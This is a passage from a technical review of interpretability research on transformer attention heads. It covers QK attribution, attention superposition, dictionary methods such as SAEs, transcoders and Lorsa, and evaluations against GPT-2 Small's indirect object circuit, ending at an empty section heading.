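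However, attributions for single texts do not establish a general rule. Another Haiku head attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1". A sweep through the years showed that this attention is strong only up to 1986, although attributions on single examples had suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999.

Researchers can look for general rules by comparing all features through the weights alone, without using text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) defines a "query specialist" as a feature that would concentrate its attention on a few key features in at least one head, and a "key hub" as one that would attract strong attention from several query features. This comparison covers the whole dictionary, but it includes pairs of features that may never occur together in real text.

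### Dictionaries trained on the attention pattern

QK attribution uses features from a dictionary trained to reconstruct the residual stream, most of which may be irrelevant to a given head. In *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) instead trained features for the attention pattern itself. One transcoder predicted the queries of all heads in a layer from the residual stream, and another predicted the keys. The main training goal was to reproduce the heads' attention patterns rather than the exact queries and keys, since the softmax makes much of their variation irrelevant. For instance, raising a score from −10 to −6 hardly matters when another token scores 5.

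Their second step was to find which query features interact with which key features. They computed a table of the interactions between every pair in every head, then trained a mask to remove as many entries as possible without changing the attention patterns. In GPT-2 Small, with 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, the full table has 69 million entries. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving 25,000 to 51,000, depending on the layer. That percentage overstates the mask's effect because 80% to 95% of the features were dead. Among live features, the mask removed 80% to 90% of the pairs.

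The reconstructed patterns were accurate in all three layers tested, with only 14 to 20 active features on each side. In a brief comparison, dictionaries that reconstructed the queries and keys directly needed about 16,000 features to reach similar accuracy. A table for dictionaries of that size would have three billion entries, which could make the masking step impractical in larger models.

Some pairs were easy to understand, such as one that matched a query feature for months with a key feature for numbers that might be the day. One query feature was active on a large share of tokens and seemed meaningless until the table showed that it interacts strongly with a key feature for the start of the text. Since heads often attend to the first token when they are otherwise inactive, this feature may turn several heads off at once. But many other features and pairs remained opaque. In layer 10,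 the same pair was the most active one for a head that copies names and for a head that suppresses them, so knowing why a head attends is not enough to tell what it does.

Anthropic's QK diagonalization avoids the large table by letting each query feature interact with only one key feature. Jermyn and colleagues passed a head's queries and keys through separate encoders and wrote the score as

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_m u_m(i)\, w_m(j),$$

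where $u_m(i)$ and $w_m(j)$ are the activations of the $m$-th query feature and the $m$-th key feature. They applied the softmax to these scores and trained the encoders to match the original attention pattern, with penalties to keep the activations sparse.

A head's score is already a sum of $d_h$ products, one for each entry of its query and key, so a decomposition is useful only if it needs far fewer terms. The team found no setup that used so few and also kept the normalized squared error below about 0.25. In almost every variant, about a thousand induction features contributed nearly all of the score, however many features were available. When they trained on all the heads of a layer together, the remaining features were active but cancelled one another out. Unlike in an autoencoder, adding features did not reduce the error.

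The induction features were often interpretable, and many went beyond repeated tokens. Some performed induction on surnames, others on syllables that start with C or K within a word. There may be many of them because a pair of single directions can detect only one kind of match, so an induction head that handles many tokens needs many pairs. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that a reasonable number of such pairs cannot reproduce attention patterns, and in 2025 they turned to features with several dimensions. The finding by He and colleagues that Lorsa reconstructs outputs less well with low-dimensional queries and keys is consistent with that suspicion.

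### Singular vectors

Another approach is to take the directions from the head's own weights, with no training at all. The singular value decomposition writes $W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, where the $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another and so are the $v_k$. The score becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

In GPT-2 Small this sum has 64 terms. Franco and Crovella (2024) found in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that a few of them usually account for the score. They treat the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise and discard it. If the terms were 3, 2, 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.7, the last four would add up to −0.1, leaving 3 and 2 as the signal. On prompts that ask a model to identify the right one of two names, the signal typically had at most 20 terms and often only two or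 three. Part of this sparsity comes from the rule, which lets negative terms cancel small positive ones. The result covers only cases in which a head gives most of its attention to one token other than the first.

It is not obvious why a singular vector should correspond to a feature. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) investigates this by adding an attention head to the toy model of superposition. The model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head's matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. The paper proves that the match is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when they interfere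 only a little.

With 20 such pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, all the pairs still aligned with singular vectors, because the model had made the relevant features nearly perpendicular to one another. Relying on nearly perpendicular features is the weak point of the argument for real models. Singular vectors are always perpendicular, and a head has at most $d_h$ of them on each side, so they cannot match a larger set of overlapping features. The target scores of the 20 pairs also differed, ranging from 7 to 26. If they had been equal, the singular values could have been equal too, and the decomposition would not have determined a unique set of directions.

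### Contrastive covariances

If researchers already suspect that a head uses a particular feature, they can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match the query in that feature with keys that do not, while keeping everything else the same. They average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract:

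$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q\, k_+^\top\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q\, k_-^\top\,].$$

In a two-dimensional example, let the first entry of each vector stand for the feature of interest and the second for another feature, $s = \pm 1$ with equal probability, that always matches. For $q = (1, s)$, $k_+ = (1, s)$ and $k_- = (-1, s)$, the averages are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

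The second feature cancels in the difference. A singular value decomposition of that difference gives the first feature's directions in the queries and keys, and the number of dimensions it occupies.

In small trained heads with two hidden variables, the method recovered the correct dimensions when the head had room for both variables. When it did not, the head stored them in superposition, with parts of one variable interacting with parts of the other, and the method no longer recovered the correct dimensions.

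In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out the members of a category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up one dimension. Exchanging the keys of a fruit and an animal within these five dimensions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other. Exchanging them within five random dimensions moved far less. For prompts such as "the jam is in box Z", they separated finding the right box by its position in the list, which took up two or three dimensions, from finding it by the word "jam", which took up nine or ten. Exchanging both sets of dimensions moved most of the attention.

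Because the score is linear in the query, the researchers could also split the score into a part for each of these two features and an unexplained remainder. In their example, part of every score remained unexplained. This method can test a hypothesis and measure how much it leaves out, but someone has to supply the hypothesis first. QK attribution requires a trained dictionary instead of a hypothesis.

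### Competition between tokens

Each of these decompositions explains a score, but what a head copies depends on its attention weights. If "Sue" has a score of 4.9 and the only other token has 2.9, the softmax gives "Sue" a weight of 0.88. If the other token's score falls to 0.9, the weight on "Sue" rises to 0.98, although every term in the table for "Sue" is unchanged. Some terms in the expansion have no effect on the weights. For example, a query feature paired with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every token's score, so the softmax cancels it.

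Kamath and colleagues can repeat QK attribution for the rival tokens, but they have no automatic way to find the rivals that matter. This makes some behaviours easy to miss. For example, a head can attend to token A when it is present and to token B otherwise by giving A a higher score, as the heads did in Greenspan and Wynroe's toy model. Luger and colleagues do not know how common this is in real models because they examined one pair of tokens at a time.

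In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, a team at Princeton found "absence rules" in GPT-2 Small, where a distracting token draws attention away from the one that would activate an output feature. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", unless the address contains "twitter". When the researchers inserted distracting words before texts that activate first-layer features, the activations fell, and they fell further with each extra copy. The texts that activate a feature most strongly are unlikely to reveal such a rule, because they usually don't contain the distracting token. The team also found features that depend on a count, including one that tends to be stronger when "games" has occurred several times.

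Singular-vector methods have begun to account for the competition between tokens for attention. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a 2025 conference poster by Franco and Crovella, replaces the softmax with "relative attention", a token's score minus the average score of all the others. This is linear, so it splits into contributions just as a score does, but an average understates the effect of a single other token with a high score. For example, if one of ten tokens has a score of 4, another has 7 and the rest have 0, the token with a score of 4 has a relative attention of 3.2, but the softmax gives it a weight of only 0.05.

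In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) work with the actual attention weight. They treat each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as a possible cause, estimate its effect on the weight, and remove the most important pairs until the weight falls below a threshold. Their circuits were typically two to ten times smaller than those based on relative attention. A language model could describe 63% of the resulting signals in GPT-2 Small better than chance, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2-2B.

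### Position

In models that rotate queries and keys by position, such as Llama and Pythia, the interaction between two features depends on the distance between their tokens. The factor for features $a$ and $b$ becomes $d_a^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j} W_K\, d_b$, where $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation. For example, if a single pair of dimensions rotates by half a radian per token and the interaction is 1 at distance zero, it falls to 0.88 between neighbouring tokens and to −0.42 at a distance of four. QK attribution can use the correct factor for each distance, but none of the features it lists represents the distance itself.

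Position matters in induction, for example. If a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, but a match between "first name" and "title" cannot select it. Kamath and colleagues left open how to account for position. Franco, Rohr and colleagues moved the rotation from the head's matrix into the token vectors, so that one set of singular vectors works at every distance. Their method then computes the score exactly, but the token vectors now mix content with position.

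GPT-2 instead adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so positions can have their own features. For one output feature, the Princeton team found "position 69" and "position 81" among the highest-scoring query features. A rule such as "If … then" might therefore hold only when the match between the words outweighs a negative interaction between their positions. The team's rules cannot express that balance because they use one feature per token.

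## How learned units correspond to the original heads

The dictionaries in the earlier sections have thousands of learned units per layer, while GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have only 12 heads per layer. Whether this difference indicates attention superposition depends on how the units are distributed over the heads. If every head performed twenty functions but no function involved more than one head, all the heads would be polysemantic and the layer would have no attention superposition.

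### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used their attention output SAEs to survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they ranked the units in its layer by the head's share of the decoder weights and kept the top ten. Robert Krzyzanowski, a co-author, then inspected these units by hand and judged whether each head's ten units shared a theme.

In layers 0 to 3, the units mostly responded to single words, word pairs and other syntax. Layers 4 to 9 had more abstract units, such as ones for phrases that give reasons, and units in the last layer mostly responded to grammar again. The survey identified induction heads, successor heads and other known types, although Krzyzanowski mostly did not know beforehand which heads other researchers had studied. It also found new types, such as a head that copies prepositions from earlier in the text.

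| Judgement of a head's top ten units | Heads |
|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Clearly in two groups | 4 |
| All other heads | 118 |

Kissane and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic". This is 130 of the 144 heads, all those outside the first row. They call it a lower bound because one unrelated unit indicates a second role, but ten related units cannot rule one out. Ten is a small sample, since most layers have about 2,000 units per head.

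But the survey could also have overcounted polysemantic heads. It classified head 5.10 as polysemantic because its ten units track unrelated kinds of context, though one could also call it a general context head. Flaws in the dictionaries are a larger concern. About 20% of randomly chosen units in these dictionaries had no clear meaning. If each of a head's top ten units independently had the same chance of being unclear, a head with a single function would have ten clear units only 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). Unclear units alone could then account for nearly all of the 90% estimate.

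The second row of the table suggests they do not. Under the same assumptions, 68% of single-job heads would have at most two unclear units, but only 22 of the 144 heads (15%) had at most two exceptions. Most heads in GPT-2 Small are therefore probably polysemantic, although the exact share depends on how strictly one judges them.

Kissane and colleagues confirmed the result for one head without using a dictionary. Based on its top units, head 10.2 appeared to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also to predict the random-looking characters at the end of shortened web addresses. The team wrote artificial texts for each task and deleted the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, deleting head 10.2 increased the loss more than deleting any other head in the layer.

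Krzyzanowski's survey found that the top units of most heads did not share one theme, though each unit could still be clear on its own. In their 2025 preprint on Lorsa, He and colleagues misreport this finding as "failed interpretation attempts for more than 90% heads" and use it as evidence that most heads have unreadable attention patterns.

The survey also provides little evidence about attention superposition. It ranks units by one head's share of the decoder weights, which favours units to which other heads contribute little. A unit spread evenly over four heads would probably not appear in any head's top ten.

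### Polysemantic heads without superposition

Luger and colleagues argued in May 2026 that a head can be polysemantic without any superposition. Their example is an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which researchers knew as a line-width head because it helps the model work out the length of the current line of text by attending from one line break to a previous one. The head also attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1", and it joins the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours account for most of the examples the team examined.

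Different tokens can produce similar vectors inside a head, so what looks like three behaviours might be a single one. As a first check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. They then plotted each set along the directions in which it varied most (principal component analysis). In all three plots, the behaviours formed separate clusters. The same check on a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions gave one continuous cloud. They treat these plots as a source of hypotheses, since the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect attention, but they are still fairly confident that the line-width head is polysemantic.

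An attention head can distinguish several unrelated features without other heads, because it writes a vector with many dimensions. If a head writes $(3, 0)$ for a year and $(0, 2)$ for a line break, a later layer that reads only the first coordinate will respond to years and ignore line breaks. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it is active for both academic citations and Korean text, later layers cannot distinguish the two from its output alone. Other neurons are needed to tell them apart, so the meaning is spread over several neurons, which is superposition by definition.

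The head still has only one attention pattern, which causes errors such as "keep in bay" when two behaviours share a source token. The line-width head avoids this problem because its behaviours start from different kinds of tokens. No token is at once the end of a year, the end of a long word and a line break, so the behaviours never compete for the attention pattern.

This argument weakens part of the case for attention superposition. The evidence that He and colleagues give for it includes polysemantic heads, such as successor heads that continue a series but also copy text and complete acronyms. Each of these heads could be doing all of this on its own. Luger and colleagues do not know whether the line-width head is also involved in superposition. They suggest looking for weights for three separate heads that each perform one of its behaviours and together reproduce its output.

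### One unit, several heads

Evidence for superposition has to come from units that combine output from several heads. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reported an early case in a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, where a player who encloses a line of the opponent's pieces flips them to their own colour. The researchers trained dictionaries on the output of every attention and MLP layer. For one position, they traced how the model recognized that a black piece between two white ones had just been flipped.

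Three units in the first attention layer each retrieved one of the last three moves. The MLP layer then combined these moves and registered the flip. Head 7 alone activated two of the units, but heads 6 and 7 both contributed to the third, which the team interpreted as attention superposition "in the wild". This evidence comes from one unit in one position, and it does not show whether the two heads made different contributions or the same one.

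Another unit in the same model shows that counting heads can be misleading. This unit, in the third attention layer, represents part of the board and drew on three earlier results. Head 5 carried two from the current player's moves, and head 2 carried one from the opponent's. The other heads contributed almost nothing to any of the three. Adding up the contributions by head would make the unit look shared between heads 2 and 5, but each head moved different information from different tokens. The two heads share an output direction but perform different computations, and the team did not count this as superposition.

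In a multitoken transcoder, a unit's head loadings show which heads it uses. In their 2025 transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues found that induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and that several features often had almost identical loadings. Grouping features by their loadings also produced other clusters that made sense, including one for tracking position within a sentence and one that probably predicts delimiters. Families of units therefore use the same mixture of heads and differ only in what they move. Cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no sharp division between small, specialized clusters and large ones for copying.

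### Oblique projection

To find out how common shared units are, He and colleagues measured how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to each Lorsa head. At a given token, let $o^h$ be the output of original head $h$ and $r^l$ the output of Lorsa head $l$. They write each original output as a weighted sum of Lorsa outputs:

$$o^h \approx \sum_l c_{hl}\, r^l .$$

The coefficient $c_{hl}$ measures how much of Lorsa head $l$'s output comes from original head $h$. The Lorsa outputs add up to nearly the same total as the original outputs, so each Lorsa head's coefficients sum to about 1 across the original heads. The method is called oblique projection because the Lorsa outputs are generally not perpendicular to one another.

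In an example with invented numbers, two Lorsa heads write $r^1 = (2, 0)$ and $r^2 = (1, 2)$, and two original heads produce the same total.

| | Output | Part of Lorsa head 1 | Part of Lorsa head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head A | (2.4, 1.0) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Original head B | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Sum | (3.0, 2.0) | 1 | 1 |

Lorsa head 1 comes almost entirely from A, while Lorsa head 2 comes equally from A and B. An orthogonal projection would give B a 0.3 share of Lorsa head 1 instead of 0.05, because $r^2$ points partly in the direction of $r^1$. The shares for Lorsa head 1 would add to 1.5.

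For each Lorsa head, He et al. found the smallest number of original heads whose contributions together exceed 90%, averaging the results over more than a million tokens. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more than three. There was no clear trend from layer to layer.

The main text of the preprint gives the share of units "spread across multiple" original heads as about 25% and cites the appendix with these counts, but the appendix puts it at about half. The 25% figure would match the appendix only if it referred to units that need at least three heads. The preprint does not explain the difference. The abstract of He and colleagues' 2026 conference version mentions the comparison with original heads but gives no number.

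Even the appendix's counts do not show how evenly the heads share a unit. A unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as spread over two heads, just like one with an even split. Averaging can also make a unit look shared. If head A supplies the unit's output in computer code and head B supplies it in ordinary prose, the average may be an even split, although the two heads never contribute to it at the same time.

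Two heads that contribute at the same time may perform the same function. For example, one Lorsa head performs induction for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both induction heads. In a path-patching test of induction in general, head 5.0 scored 4.00 and head 5.7 scored 0.62, so the even split for "you" is not typical of the two heads. Someone who inspected either head alone would still recognize induction, so this unit is not hidden in the way that makes superposition a problem.

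A learned unit that comes entirely from one head may be only part of an attention unit, since Lorsa splits copying into many learned units.

### Restricting each feature to one head

Jermyn and colleagues tested the importance of sharing by comparing their single-head transcoders, which don't allow it, with ordinary multitoken transcoders. The single-head versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error.

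Their features also looked worse, attending more often between tokens that seemed unrelated or did not fit the pattern of the feature's other examples. The team considered the result moderate evidence for attention superposition.

The extra features show that several heads often carry the same information to similar output directions, but they do not show why. Suppose three induction heads all copy "Potter", each with a different strength depending on the text. An ordinary transcoder can represent this with one feature that uses all three heads, while a single-head transcoder may need up to three. L0 would then be up to three times as high, even though each original head performs induction by itself. A transcoder with more freedom should fit somewhat better in any case. The decline in interpretability is harder to explain this way, but the team judged interpretability by inspection and gave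 no score.

Lorsa's test with frozen query and key weights may well be compatible with the previous result, even though limiting each Lorsa head to one original attention pattern raised the unexplained variance only from 11.2% to 12.4%. Undoing a small increase in error can take many more active units. For instance, if each doubling of the number of active units (L0) lowered the error by a tenth, getting from 12.4% back to about 11.2% would take twice as many units.

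Sharing may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' value vectors in layers 4 and 10 of their 18-layer model, first separately and then together. The joint dictionary reached the same error with about half as many active units as the two separate ones combined, which they consider significant evidence that attention representations span layers. But a value vector is only what a head reads from the residual stream. If a feature remains in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10 and heads in both layers read it, a joint dictionary can represent it with one unit instead of two. That would halve the number of active units even if the two layers used the feature for entirely different purposes.

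Evidence from the model's weights is similarly indirect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the spread of its query and key components over many heads "weak evidence" of computation across heads. A component can have weight in a head without that weight affecting what the model does.

### The search for a confirmed example

Jermyn and colleagues reported significant evidence of attention superposition in 2025. A year later, Luger and colleagues, a team that included Jermyn, wrote that they suspect it exists but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Both statements can be true because the transcoder comparison concerns the average over 100,000 features, and nobody has traced any one feature through its heads to establish that the heads compute it jointly.

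Luger and colleagues want an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are considered together. A group of heads in Haiku that jointly decide where to break a line does not qualify, because each is interpretable alone. The Lorsa unit for "you" fails for the same reason. The "Which" unit in GELU-2L comes closer, but its three main heads may be performing separate, similar operations.

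Luger and colleagues would also like to find a behaviour hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active. Researchers who judge a head only by the texts where it is most active would miss such a behaviour. In earlier dictionary work, Anthropic found a comparable case among MLP neurons, a feature for Hebrew text. A confirmed example in attention heads would give researchers something to reproduce in toy models. Without one, it is unclear whether the superposition in those models resembles anything that real heads do.

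So far, the clearest cases of a computation spread across heads come from models trained on artificial data. In *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, some individual heads looked uninterpretable, but their combined output performed exactly the computation that theory predicted. The study recovered this computation with a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what each head writes into a given part of the residual stream. The researchers knew which parts to examine because they had designed the data. In a language model, a dictionary would have to identify these parts, and its errors would carry over into the measurement.

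## Testing dictionaries on the indirect object circuit

Researchers can check a language model's dictionary against a circuit (a set of components that together produce one behaviour) that others have worked out without using a dictionary. The known circuit plays no part in the dictionary's training, so if the dictionary's units correspond to the circuit's steps, they probably reflect something the model uses. If they don't, either the dictionary has missed something or the account of the circuit is wrong.

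### The circuit, head by head

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes prompts containing two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. Across 100,000 sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

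To find the heads responsible, the team worked backwards from the output using path patching. They replaced a head's output with the output it gives on a sentence that has the same template but three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". This sentence keeps the grammar but doesn't repeat a name, so the logit difference falls if the task depends on the head. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

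| Class | Active at | Attends mainly to | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | Record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | Provide the same signal by another route |
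| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Final "to" | Second "John" | Pass the signal to the name movers' queries |
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Final "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers (eight heads) | Final "to" | Varies | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) steer the name movers away from "John" using two kinds of information, the name and its position. The position information has the larger effect and comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name appeared in a different position. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing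 the name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. How the heads represent position remained an open question.

The team checked that the name movers copy names in general by passing the vectors at name tokens through each head's OV circuit and converting the results to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

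Replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average reduced the logit difference by only 0.46, so the circuit retains 87% of the model's performance.

### Which reconstructions preserve the behaviour

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested their attention output SAEs for GPT-2 Small on this task. They replaced one layer's attention output at a time with its reconstruction, then measured the logit difference and how far the predicted probabilities of all tokens shifted.

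| Layer | Circuit heads in these layers | Effect of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Duplicate-token | Logit difference drops notably |
| 1–6 | Previous-token, duplicate-token, induction | Logit difference roughly unchanged |
| 7–8 | S-inhibition | Logit difference drops notably |
| 9–11 | Name movers of all kinds | Logit difference rises, but predictions shift a lot |

The rise in the last three layers is not an improvement. Kissane and colleagues suspect that these dictionaries lack units for the negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of "Mary". When they replaced several layers at once, the reconstructions were again adequate only for the layers with previous-token and induction heads, so they could not trace the whole circuit through dictionary units.

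General quality scores would not have predicted which layers fail. The layer 0 dictionary recovers 99% of the loss and is tied for the highest share of interpretable units, yet it harms performance on this task, while the layer 1 dictionary recovers only 78% and preserves performance. An average over ordinary text can obscure the loss of information that one task depends on.

Kissane and colleagues think the middle layers need only general units, such as "this token is a repeat", while the late layers need a separate unit for each name. Any one name is rare in the training text, so an SAE has little chance to learn a unit for it.

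### Before or after "and"

The team then looked for the position signal in layer 5, which contains induction heads. Hundreds of units were active at the second "John" on at least one prompt. The researchers deleted these units one at a time, and only three of the deletions lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Path patching from the units to the values of the S-inhibition heads identified the same three.

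Deleting the error term had only a minor effect, but according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), removing the error terms of residual stream dictionaries from a circuit severely disrupts the model.

All three units respond to repeated tokens, two of them when the token earlier stood before "and", and the third when it stood after. The first two are important on prompts where "John" comes first, as in "John and Mary … John", and the third is important when "John" comes second. All three draw mainly on head 5.5, whose attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both cases, so the difference is hard to see from the head alone.

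This suggested that the position signal records which side of "and" the name was on, rather than its place in the sentence or its distance from the repeat. Swapping the two names changes all three at once.

The researchers tested the idea without the dictionary. They ran the model on altered prompts and inserted the resulting attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" of the original prompt. In one version, they changed every name and added filler both at the start, such as "It was a nice day", and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% corresponds to deleting the two outputs and 100% to leaving them unchanged.

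In the other version, they changed only the word "and".

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 67.8% |
| "with" | 46.9% |
| "alongside" | 43.6% |
| Comma | 34.5% |
| "besides" | 33.2% |
| "including" | 28.9% |

One changed word therefore did more damage than three larger changes together. Taken alone, the 93% figure could also reflect a signal for "first name" or "second name", because the altered prompts kept the names in order. The replacements also kept the order, which counts against that explanation.

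Kissane and colleagues also propose that the signal depends only on which side of "and" the name is on, but their results are not enough to establish this. Every replacement for "and" kept more than a quarter of the logit difference, and "plus" kept two thirds, so the signal may depend on joining words more generally. A similar unit in layer 3 responds to "or" as well as "and". Some of the remaining difference may also be unrelated to position, because deleting the two outputs also removes the information that the name is a repeat.

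The dictionary also showed what later heads do with the signal. The team followed it from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 into the QK circuit of name mover 9.9. If $o$ is layer 5's attention output at the second "John" and $x_j$ is the residual stream at a name earlier in the text, this path contributes

$$\big(W_{OV}^{8.6}\, o\big)^\top\, W_{QK}^{9.9}\; x_j$$

to the name mover's attention score, if we ignore layer normalization and the weight that head 8.6 gives to the second "John". Expressing $o$ and $x_j$ as sums of dictionary units splits the contribution into pairs, as in QK attribution. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance over 100 prompts, while all the terms that involve a reconstruction error explained about 15%.

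On the key side, the important units respond to names that follow "and". The pairs lower that name's score when it is "John", as the term "S-inhibition" suggests, but raise it when it is "Mary". On those prompts, head 8.6 directs attention towards the correct name as well as away from the wrong one, although its label describes only the latter.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

The "and" finding shows that a dictionary can correct an established account, but it doesn't measure how much of the circuit a dictionary captures. To measure this, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with supervised dictionaries made from three known variables: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first.

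A supervised dictionary approximates an activation $a$, such as one head's query or output at one token, by

$$\hat a = \bar a + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{subject}} + u_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation over all prompts. Each $u$ is the average over prompts that share one value of a variable, minus $\bar a$. For example, if $\bar a$ is $(1, 1)$ and the average over prompts with the answer "Mary" is $(3, 1)$, the "Mary" feature is $(2, 0)$. To change the answer from "Mary" to "Anna", researchers subtract the "Mary" feature and add the "Anna" feature. Simple averages work here because the three variables vary independently. In general, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting the features by least squares.

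The comparison used two kinds of SAE, one trained on prompts from the task and the other on ordinary web text, mostly with 1,024 and 8,192 units respectively. Each SAE was trained on activations from a single head, so the results do not transfer directly to SAEs trained on concatenated head outputs.

**Approximation.** A good reconstruction should be sufficient for the task, so the logit difference should survive when $\hat a$ replaces $a$. It should also be necessary. If $\hat a$ contains everything relevant, replacing $a$ with $\bar a + (a - \hat a)$ should do as much damage as replacing it with $\bar a$. The necessity score is

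$$1 - \frac{\lvert L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{removed}} \rvert}{\lvert L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{orig}} \rvert},$$

where each $L$ is a logit difference. If it is 3.3 in the unchanged model, 0.3 with average activations and 0.9 after removing the reconstruction, the score is 0.8.

The supervised dictionaries did well on both measures with three active features per activation. The task SAEs did clearly worse but were still usable, and the web-text SAEs did worst.

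To test control, the researchers took two prompts that differ in one variable, with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$. A greedy algorithm chose up to $k$ units to remove from $a_s$ or add from the reconstruction of $a_t$, to bring the edited activation as close as possible to $a_t$. An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same token as it does when $a_t$ itself replaces $a_s$. The test doesn't require the units to mean anything to a human, so it avoids favouring dictionaries that use the researchers' own concepts.

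Edits that exchanged a single supervised feature succeeded more than 80% of the time. Changing two, four or six units in the task SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The test had little power for the subject's name because the prediction was often the same without an edit. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes and sometimes failed even then. In many cases, the edit discarded nearly the whole reconstruction.

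As a check, the team trained task SAEs with decoder directions frozen at random values. These performed much worse than ordinary task SAEs, so the test can detect useful directions. But they performed about as well as the web-text SAEs. The frozen SAEs had the advantage of training on the task's own prompts, and the team had not tuned any SAEs exhaustively. Even so, the result counts against the idea that an SAE trained on ordinary text will provide useful directions for an arbitrary task.

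**Interpretability.** To measure whether a unit represents a property such as "the answer is Mary", Makelov and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose 50 prompts have the answer "Mary", and a unit is active on 40 prompts, 30 of which have that answer. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.67. The team also considered combinations, such as a name in a certain position, and groups of up to 10 names (30 for the web-text SAEs).

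Both kinds of SAE had many high-scoring units, and the units matched the heads' known functions. For example, units in the name movers' outputs represented particular answers. For the task SAEs, keeping only units that scored at least 0.6 often preserved much of the performance, and removing those units eliminated much of it. Editing with the highest-scoring units worked almost as well as the unrestricted search.

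Makelov and colleagues found that the duplicate-token heads in layer 0 have almost only units for particular subject names, while the one in layer 3 also has units for position. Layer 0 may therefore need many rare, name-specific units, as the late layers do, which may help explain why the layer 0 dictionary of Kissane and colleagues failed.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

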